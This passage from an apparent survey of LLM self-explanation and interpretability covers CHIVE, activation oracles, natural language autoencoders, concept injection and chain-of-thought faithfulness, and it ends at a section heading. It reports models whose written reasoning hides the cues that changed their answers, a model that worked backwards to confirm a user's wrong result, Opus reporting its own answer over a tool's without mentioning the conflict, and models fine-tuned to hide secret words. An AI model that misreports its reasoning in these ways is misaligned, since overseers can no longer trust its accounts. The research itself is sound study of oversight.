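To get more varied labels, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE. It finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests what causes it:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot users, many times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
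3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, one task for Gemma 3 27B was to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed max and min to "a" and "b". Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference.

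Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim is true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. The pipeline discards claims that fall in between. So the claim about renaming the values is true, and the claim about removing the rest of the script is false. During training, a model sees its own response and a claim, and learns to answer yes or no.

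Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model ran its own investigations, so it couldn't simply have learned from a stronger model. Both became much better at judging claims from new conversations, including transcripts from PETRI, a tool that tests models in risky scenarios. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training.

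The training also helped with hints, although none of it targeted them. Earlier methods had transferred only between similar settings, such as from one kind of hint to another. The table gives the share of influenced answers that each model identified, followed by its false-positive rate.

| Model making the prediction | User's stated opinion | Cue in an exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
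| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Opus 4.8 predicting Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Opus 4.8 predicting Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the smaller model nearly always said that the hint mattered, and the larger one hardly ever said so. Training made both better at telling when the hint mattered, but the larger model still missed most of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer.

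A yes-or-no claim also helps the model by naming the possible cause, whereas in real use people usually want the model to find the cause itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the agents' full explanations, with mixed results. On hints, the larger model's accuracy at deciding whether to blame the cue rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus, but the smaller model didn't improve. On other conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped predictors, but their study used structured questions about familiar matters such as heart disease, while CHIVE collects odd behaviour and mistakes.

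### Would reading the activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read activations could improve predictions of what an edit would do. They gave Opus 4.8 the transcript and let it query one of three tools about Gemma. One answers questions about activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third lists the active features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool, so none of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions much worse.

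The tools often showed that Gemma represented both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The tool that writes descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

The researchers didn't let Opus change the prompt or the activations, since that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against methods that intervene on a network, such as those used to trace Haiku's addition. It also doesn't show whether the activations lacked the causal information or the tools failed to extract it.

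### Access or a better theory?

A model that learns to predict its own behaviour might be using information from its own processing, or it might have learned a better theory of how it behaves. Karvonen and colleagues ran the cross-trained comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. In both directions, the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one. Li and colleagues used the same two models and found a large advantage for Qwen on hints.

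Other results also conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that, after training, models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour, and in some cases Qwen explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b did show an advantage in one task. The paper concludes that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining its own behaviour.

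Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that varied tasks need more data to show it. The length of the answers could also matter. In the hint task, Qwen can work out its one-letter answer in a single forward pass, while Llama has to learn which mistakes Qwen makes across dozens of subjects. CHIVE's questions are about behaviour in responses of up to 500 tokens, which a model can't simulate in one pass. This would be consistent with self-prediction failing on film reviews and stories. It doesn't fully explain why Llama had no advantage on "Are you sure?", where it only had to predict whether it would change its answer. Running CHIVE on behaviour that shows up in a single word would test whether length matters.

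If self-simulation explains the advantage on hints, the model has privileged access to its answers but not necessarily to its reasons. It could predict that it would answer A with the hint and B without it, then compare the two.

For the CHIVE claims, a better theory is the more likely explanation. Opus matched the trained models without learning anything specific about them, so much of what they needed must be general knowledge about how language models behave. But the trained models did slightly better than Opus when the researchers included claims about vaguer causes, so some of that knowledge was specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training models to predict their average rates of behaviour didn't help them predict their responses to particular items, and training on single prompts didn't help them predict their general tendencies. If the models had gained a general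 ability to consult their own processing, they should have improved at both.

A theory can predict behaviour well enough for many users, but it may go out of date when later training changes the model. The introspective coupling results are encouraging because Qwen's explanations changed along with its behaviour, at least for the kind of cue it had learned to explain.

### Knowing what mattered and knowing how

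Even a perfect prediction of an edit's effect reveals little about how the network used the input. Karvonen and colleagues note that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation. But the agents' reports, which served as training targets, sometimes go further. The report on randomNum has Gemma say that the names "max" and "min" led it to "override" arithmetic it had traced correctly. The experiments show that the names matter, but not that anything was overridden. Gemma might have used the arithmetic to write out the steps but not to produce the summary. Training on such a report teaches a model to make an untested claim about its own computation.

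Different processes can also give the same label. For example, one network might score each option from the question and then add 2 points to the option the hint names. If A scores 1, B scores 2.5 and the hint names A, this network answers A with the hint and B without it. A second network might copy the hinted letter when there is a hint and otherwise pick the option with the higher score. Both get the label "would change to B" if the hint is removed. More experiments could tell them apart, because on a question where B leads by 3 points before the hint is added, a hint naming A would switch the second network's answer to A but not the first's.

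But a third network might first compute how far its top-scoring option is ahead, and copy the hint only when the lead is less than 2 points. It would give the same answers as the first network, with or without a hint, so by the two-network argument their labels would match. Accurate accounts of the two would still differ, because the first network weighs the hint against the question while the third decides whether to copy it. Li and colleagues also trained models on labels taken from inside the network, which can differ between networks that give the same answers.

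## Can models be trained to describe their internal activations?

Researchers can distinguish two networks that always give the same answers by looking inside them, and they can turn what they find into training targets. Barez and colleagues call this line of research *introspective interpretability*.

Besides their experiment with hints, Li and colleagues trained models on two kinds of label from inside a network. All three experiments minimise the same loss:

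$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_E\big(T(M, q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the *target*, the model that the explanations are about, and $E$ is the *explainer*, the model in training. $T$ is a procedure that researchers run on the target to answer a question $q$. This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning again, but a measurement of the target now supplies the text that a person or another model would otherwise have written. The questions are of three kinds:

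- *Feature description* asks which inputs activate a certain direction in the target's activations. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names".
- *Activation patching* asks what happens if researchers replace some of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". The label gives the resulting answer and whether it changed.
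- *Input ablation* asks what happens if researchers remove part of the prompt, such as a hint. This gives a counterfactual label.

### Describing a feature

For feature descriptions, Li and colleagues put a vector from the target into the explainer's input, where a word's embedding would normally go. The explainer then had to complete a sentence such as "At layer 12, this vector encodes". The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features, much like the substitute model for Haiku. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of descriptions that language models wrote after seeing the text on which each feature is most active.

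The target was Llama-3.1-8B. After training, the explainers described 1,550 features they had not seen, and a GPT model judged how close each description was to the feature's label. Li and colleagues also tried two harder inputs: complete activations, which mix many features, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. These have no labels, so a second model used each description to predict where the vector would be active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All scores in the table are out of 100.

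| Explainer | New features | Complete activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
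| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The training works, because the explainer does much better than a method that copies the label of the most similar feature. It also needs little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, and Qwen reached 35%.

Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. Li and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed 43.5% to poor labels, about 27% to real mistakes by the explainer, 18% to features too rarely active to describe well, and 11% to the judge. In one case, a feature that was active on phrases such as "rather than" was labeled as a feature for technical terms about computation, but the explainer correctly described it as a feature for comparisons and contrasts.

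A model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on if their errors are scattered, because no consistent pattern connects the errors to the vectors. It can't if the labeling tool makes the same kind of error everywhere. Neuronpedia's labels describe the inputs that activate a feature but never what the feature contributes to the answer, so an explainer that reproduced them perfectly would omit that contribution too. For Haiku's lookup feature, it would mention numbers ending in 6 and 9 but not the feature's role in producing 95.

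### Whose activations?

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their internals, in the sense that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. But two models closely related to the target scored as well as the target did on new features. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored higher than Gemma itself (57.1 versus 43.5), probably because the instruction-tuned version is better at following requests to explain.

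An explainer's success seems to depend on whether it represents things in the same way as the target. Li and colleagues compared each model's activations with the target's on the same text and found a similarity of about 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.1% for Qwen. A direction that represents "city names" in the target therefore means much the same in Llama-3-8B, whose layers already process such vectors, while Qwen has to learn an unfamiliar representation. In general, descriptions were better when the activations were more similar.

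The 70B model provides a more direct test. Its activations differ in size from the target's, so it receives the target's vectors through a learned linear map. Training this map first to align the two models' activations raised the score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The explainer could then read the target's vectors better, though it was still a different model. On the same measure, even the untrained Llama (43.3) beat the trained Qwen (21.1).

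Every explainer in the table receives the vector, so this advantage comes from decoding it more easily, not from privileged access in the sense of having information that outsiders lack. The experiment also supplies the vector as input and labels it as something to explain. A chatbot explaining its own answer would have to pick out the relevant activations from everything its attention can reach.

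The other complication is that training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed. By the end, Llama is describing the features of the model it was before this training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining a fixed, pretrained model is more useful. The success of closely related models makes the problem less serious, because a model that can describe its predecessor's activations can probably describe its own if training hasn't changed them much. Testing that conjecture would mean taking new vectors from the trained explainer and checking its descriptions of them.

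So "self" here means something like "a model from the same family, before it learned to explain". That is no drawback for someone auditing a model, since an accurate description is useful whichever model writes it, but it matters when the description is supposed to be evidence that a chatbot can introspect.

### Predicting a patch without the patch

Activation patching is closer to a process explanation because it tests what an internal state does. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of patches to itself 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, predicted the exact result of patches to Qwen 54.1% of the time. For patches to Llama, Llama's accuracy was 48.6% and Qwen's was 41.7%.

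Li and colleagues then trained explainers without showing them the activation that the patch inserts. Accuracy fell only to 59.9% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama. Each model still explained itself better than the other model explained it *with* the activation. Most of what the explainers learned must therefore have come from the prompt, the position of the patch and the kinds of answers the target tends to give. The prompt listed the possible answers, which made guessing easier. Seeing the activation helped a little, but most of each model's advantage at explaining itself doesn't depend on reading it.

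### Activation oracles

Another way to get correct answers is to ask about things that the researchers already know from the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about activations from the original. The prompt to this oracle contains placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v_i$ from the original model, scaled to the size of the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

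$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The training set has about a million examples. Some ask about instructions the original model had received, some ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Finding the correct answers doesn't require an interpretability tool, so they don't contain a tool's errors. But these answers are about the text, and researchers want the oracle to answer questions about the model after training.

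Some evidence suggests that a model can be trained to describe internal activations. In the hardest test, such a model, called an oracle, was given activations from copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across three tests with secrets, the oracles beat every earlier method that used the models' internals. On one of the three, though, a method that used only text did better than the oracles. It usually had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

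Other tests of such methods can be answered without activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) re-examined questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country has. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly when given only the original text and the question. An earlier form of oracle, trained to read the activations, also scored 64%. For a second model, Ministral, the score was 68% with the text alone and 61% with the oracle. The researchers also trained a network to recover the text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as the oracle on most of the questions.

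An oracle can therefore appear to report what a target model is computing when it has only worked out what the target was reading. It may also answer from its own knowledge, as it often did when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues arranged for it to know facts that the target didn't. An oracle that knows the school method for addition could work out that the target is adding 36 and 59 and describe carrying the 1, which would be as much a reconstruction as Haiku's own account.

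The simplest form of this criticism doesn't apply to the secret words, because they aren't in the text. But the oracles have other weaknesses, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among them. It reports that four changes to the training improved the oracles' capabilities only marginally, but made them much more convenient to use.

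### Reconstruction as the reward

Natural language autoencoders do without labels after an initial stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the target. One, the *verbaliser* $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor* $R$, receives only the description and has to produce the activation again. A training step goes as follows:

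1. Take activations from one layer of the target as it processes ordinary text.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions $z$ of each.
3. Adjust the reconstructor so that $R(z)$ comes closer to $h$.
4. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor came closer.

Leaving aside a rescaling, the verbaliser's reward is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

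The researchers report the share of variation between activations that the reconstructor recovers. This share is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 if its output is always exactly right. The share reached 0.6 to 0.8 for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

This reward depends on the network's internal activations, so the two-network argument doesn't apply to it. If two networks add in different ways and have different activations halfway through, a description that earns a high reward for one will generally earn less for the other. But the reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To avoid this, the researchers first fine-tune both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for straying far from that style.

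Those summaries are an odd foundation for a method meant to reveal what a model is doing, because Opus 4.5 saw only a piece of text when researchers asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text breaks off. The verbaliser begins by imitating these explanations inferred from text, and the reward then corrects them only as far as reconstructing the activation requires.

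The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then looked for and found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The verbaliser also has an advantage over an oracle because nobody asks it leading questions. One oracle trained by the same researchers, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave an invented reason about memorable brand names.

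Verbalisers also work on models closely related to the one they were trained on, as the results for feature descriptions would suggest. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them unchanged to twelve fine-tuned models hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text.

### How a false description can earn the reward

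Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without being true of what the activation does. Their hypothetical description makes two claims: the activation occurs on words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. If so, training doesn't favor a true claim about softening bad news over a false one.

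The same could happen with addition. Suppose that an activation from the middle of 36+59 encodes three things: that the task is addition, that the sum is near 92, and that it ends in 5. Consider two descriptions:

- "Adding two numbers. Combines an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5."
- "Adding two numbers. Has carried the 1, for a sum near 92 that ends in 5."

Both descriptions contain everything needed to rebuild the activation. If the reconstructor produces the same vector from each, they receive the same reward. The false description could even receive a higher reward. If the verbaliser often writes "carried the 1" when the target model is adding, the reconstructor can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of addition, and the phrase then improves the reconstruction.

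Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor penalises false claims by deleting single claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect these trends if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstruction kept improving. Every claim in this test was about the text the target had read, which a person can check, rather than about what the target was doing.

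Intervening on the model's activations gives better evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". This supports the claim about a plan, but training doesn't include such interventions, so a description that hasn't been tested this way is supported only by its reconstruction score.

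Other researchers have tried to improve the reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that a single best guess discards information, because two descriptions can fit different sets of activations that have the same average. Their reward scores a description by the whole range of activations compatible with it, and they report that this curbs the growth of false claims during training. It still compares descriptions with activations, not with the effects of those activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, but explicitly leaves out whether the claim describes the computation that follows.

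Process explanations depend on that computation. The gap may also help explain why tools that read activations gave no benefit in CHIVE, where a prediction required knowing which part of the prompt caused which behaviour. One remedy would be to also reward verbalisers for predicting the results of interventions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training them on patching experiments. However, verbalisers might learn to predict these results without relying on the activation, since Li and colleagues' explainers lost little accuracy at predicting the effects of patches when they couldn't see it.

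### Training on injected concepts

In concept injection, researchers choose what to inject, so the labels don't depend on a tool that could be wrong. Untrained models detect injections unreliably, and Lindsey had suggested that a little training might make their detection more uniform. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, tried this with DeepSeek-7B, a far smaller model than the ones Lindsey tested. In half of the training examples, he added a vector for one of 40 concepts to layer 20 of 32, only at the last token of the prompt, and the target reply was "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. In the other half, he injected nothing, and the target reply was a denial.

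The prompts in both halves were the same, so the right reply can't be predicted from the text. A model that ignored its activations could do no better than give each kind of reply a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 nats. It can get a lower loss only by using information about the injection. Ordinary explanations of addition describe carrying digits regardless of what the network did, so a model can learn to predict them without using information about its activations.

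Before training, DeepSeek mostly replied that, as an AI model, it could not detect thoughts. It detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials, and falsely claimed a detection in 4 of 60 trials without an injection. After training, it made no false claims in 60 such trials. With 20 new concepts, it reported an injection 95% of the time at every strength. It also named the concept 85% of the time at the weakest strength and 55% at the strongest, where it often got stuck repeating "I detect". The 60 trials without an injection may amount to fewer than 60 independent tests, because no injected concept distinguished the "volcano" trial from the "glacier" trial.

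Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, used Gemma 3 27B and stricter conditions. They injected vectors at their natural strength and only into the prompt, and asked the model to detect and name the concept in separate questions. Separating the questions guards against the model claiming detection just so it can talk about the concept. In their pilot tests, an untrained model claimed detection much less often when it could answer only yes or no. To account for the explainer changing during training, they recalculated the vectors every 50 training steps.

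Gemma learned to detect new concepts with 100% accuracy and to name them with 84% accuracy. A model trained only on detection improved only a little at naming. Neither kind of training transferred much to classifying the injected concept, for instance as living or nonliving, or to thinking about a concept on request while writing something unrelated. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the mechanism may have little to do with a model of the self. They also describe a later study by Rivera and Africa, in which trained models with as few as 9 billion parameters turned many different injected vectors towards one shared direction that signals detection.

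These reports are accurate and grounded in the activations, unlike most explanations that come from ordinary training. Fonseca Rivera argues that they also meet Lindsey's requirement that the detection come before the model mentions the concept, but he doesn't claim that the model represents its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their own tests because fine-tuning may add a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. The limited transfer in Gemma fits this view, and suggests that training a model to report injected words would not also teach it to report how it adds numbers.

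### What a test on addition would need

Training on accurate labels might still teach a model to explain how it adds. To test this, researchers would have to vary the model's method of addition while keeping the text the same, as the injection studies did with concepts. If every label described an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5, the model could just memorize that explanation, as it presumably memorized the one about carrying.

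One design would use adapters that make the same model add in different ways. Some would lead it to carry, others to combine an estimate with a last digit. The experiment would have several requirements:

- Researchers would trace the circuit under each adapter and confirm it by suppressing features, since a wrong label would teach the model a false account.
- They would keep only sums for which both methods give the same answer, so that the answer doesn't reveal the method.
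- They would ask for the explanation in an ordinary conversation after the answer, without handing the model any vector to describe.
- They would test the model with adapters it had not met in training. Otherwise it could learn to recognise some side effect of each adapter and recite the matching explanation.
- They would train a second model on the same conversations and labels. With the two methods equally common, it should do no better than guessing.

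If the first model gave the right explanation under new adapters, researchers could then change the method partway through and check whether the explanation changed too. If it did, that would show that training can make an explanation depend on the circuit that produced the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing from the activations available to later tokens, or the training might have been too short for the model to learn to find it.

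None of these research groups reports having run such a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closest. In their example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer in place of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and the early answer influenced the reply more than the tool's answer did.

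In this case, a description generated from the activations correctly identified the source of an answer when the model's own reply did not. But a separate verbaliser produced that description, and it doesn't explain how Opus calculated 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their method can't currently reveal "the algorithms a model implements".

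## Does reasoning training widen or narrow the gap?

Oracles and verbalisers are meant to put a network's hidden steps into words after the fact. Reasoning training changes the problem, because the model writes down some of its steps before it answers. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists written reasoning as on by default from the Claude 5 generation onwards, and developers can't turn it off on several models.

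Someone who wants to know how such a model reached an answer could be reading any of three texts:

- The chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it.
- A follow-up explanation comes after the answer. If the chain of thought is still in the context (the text that the network receives as input), the model can reread it.
- If the software has removed the chain of thought, the model has only the question and its own answer to work from when it explains.

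Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. Most experiments measure something narrower, usually whether the text mentions a cue that changed the answer.

### Working that the model can reread

Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by writing "6+9=15, put down 5, carry 1, 3+5+1=9." When the network adds the tens, the carried 1 is already a token in its input. If the network uses that token, the model really has carried the 1, and it can confirm this later by rereading the line.

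The working describes only what happens from one token to the next. To produce the 15, the network still has to add 6 and 9 inside a forward pass, perhaps with a lookup feature like Haiku's, and the text doesn't include this calculation. Later passes also read stored activations, so the text isn't the only link between tokens. Written reasoning therefore replaces one large hidden calculation with several small hidden ones, with readable results in between.

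A model that can produce 95 in a single pass may also write out the columns without using them. This can be tested by changing "carry 1" to "carry 2" partway through. A model that relied on its working would add 3+5+2 and answer 105, while a model that had already computed the sum would still answer 95. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023, cutting chains of thought short or adding mistakes to them. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the text's influence on the answer in these tests varied substantially from task to task.

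On some tasks, a model's written reasoning clearly influences its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item, such as Einstein, that appeared over 99% of the time on average. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to avoid that item. After that, the item appeared in only 7% to 14% of the Qwen models' lists, and in 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the reason. However, deciding to leave something out is an unusually direct reasoning step.

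Many ordinary steps seem to have much less effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimates how far each written step changes the model's commitment to its answer. Across 70 combinations of model and test, it counts 103,218 steps with a negligible effect. About 85% of these came from problems where the model had not settled on an answer unusually early, so early commitment can't explain most of them. The paper calls these steps "confabulated", but that term is stronger than the measurement supports, because a step that sets up an equation may leave the model's commitment unchanged and still be necessary for what follows.

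### A real square root and an invented cosine

In the study of Haiku's addition, researchers also compared the model's written calculations with activity inside the network. One longer problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote 0.8, and the attribution graph contained features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched a calculation that had taken place.

Another problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out without a calculator. It wrote down a value anyway, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a calculation that could have produced it.

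In a third case, the user said they had multiplied this cosine by 5, rounded down and got 4, and asked Haiku to check. Haiku confirmed the answer, writing that the cosine is about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The graph showed that the network got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, finding the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

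In this last case, the network may really have done the multiplication, since once 0.8 was in the text, it could read the number and multiply it by 5. But the chain of thought misrepresented the origin of the 0.8, which was produced inside a forward pass. A reader could check every line of arithmetic after the cosine without finding this fault.

These examples are hand-picked. The least certain is the one where the model invented a cosine without being given a suggested answer, since an incomplete graph can miss a calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't a reasoning model. It wrote out its steps because it was prompted to, so the examples show how written steps can go wrong but not how reasoning training affects them.

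### What a reward for the answer leaves out

Reasoning training mainly rewards the final answer. If $z$ is a chain of thought for the question $x$, and $R(y)$ is the reward for the answer $y$, training tries to raise the average reward:

$$J = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, z)\, R(y)$$

The text $z$ affects this average only through the answers it leads to. Suppose a question comes with the remark that a professor favours D. In one chain of thought, the model writes that B looked better but that it will defer to the professor. In another, it gives reasons for D and never mentions the professor. If both lead to D equally often, they receive the same reward, even though only the first identifies the remark as the cause.

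Training can still indirectly reward a model for mentioning the professor. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest that models mention influences because writing a consideration down helps them weigh it against others, and so get more questions right. This incentive would disappear if following the hint always earned the reward, because the model would have nothing to weigh.

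Length penalties work in the other direction. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token reduces the reward by 0.0005. Discussing the professor for 60 tokens then lowers the reward by 0.03, so it raises the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more than 3 percentage points more likely. Chua and Evans tested whether favouring shorter responses also favours silence about the cue. They compared pairs of responses in which the same reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response described the cue's influence. Choosing the shorter response meant choosing the silent one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

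Researchers have found that rewarding a chain of thought for how it looks can make it a less accurate account of the computation behind the answer. Developers of earlier chatbots often used a reward model to score the whole response, including any written reasoning. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o play this role and rate these chatbots' responses on how well they followed instructions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o preferred responses that didn't mention a cue that had changed the answer over responses that did in 63% to 71% of cases. A grader that sees only one response can't tell that the cue changed the answer, so an honest admission may look like confusion or a mistake. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that outsiders can't examine.

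### The hint tests of 2025

The most often quoted figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning brought a modest improvement, which then levelled off.

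Chen and colleagues also studied training in which models learned to exploit hints to earn reward. The models increasingly relied on the hints, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. We would expect this if the incentive to mention a hint comes from having to weigh it, since a hint that reliably earns reward doesn't need to be weighed.

Neither figure shows whether reasoning training made things better or worse, because that requires a comparison with ordinary models. Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with the closest ordinary counterpart of each. They looked only at questions where adding a cue switched the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. Another model then judged whether the first had written in its reasoning that the cue changed its answer. Repeating the cue's words didn't count. The table gives the share of switched answers that passed this test.

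| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside an option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the professor only 7% of the time. The ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning, so having somewhere to mention a cue doesn't fully explain the difference. Asking the ordinary models to include all relevant factors didn't significantly help.

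A model that said the cue influenced it every time would do well on this measure, so Chua and Evans also counted false alarms. The reasoning models still scored higher than the non-reasoning models. But they did no better than they would have by mentioning the cue at random when the cue was an inserted answer or a user asking "Are you sure?" In the "Are you sure?" case, every model's rate was close to zero.

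Reinforcement learning may not be essential to this improvement. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, without using reinforcement learning on the Llama model. The fine-tuned model mentioned the professor 48% of the time, while the ordinary Llama almost never did. A model can therefore learn by imitation to write down what influences it, much as it learns to describe carrying. However, the fine-tuned model did not acquire all of DeepSeek-R1's ability. It mentioned the black square 9% of the time, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

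### Newer models

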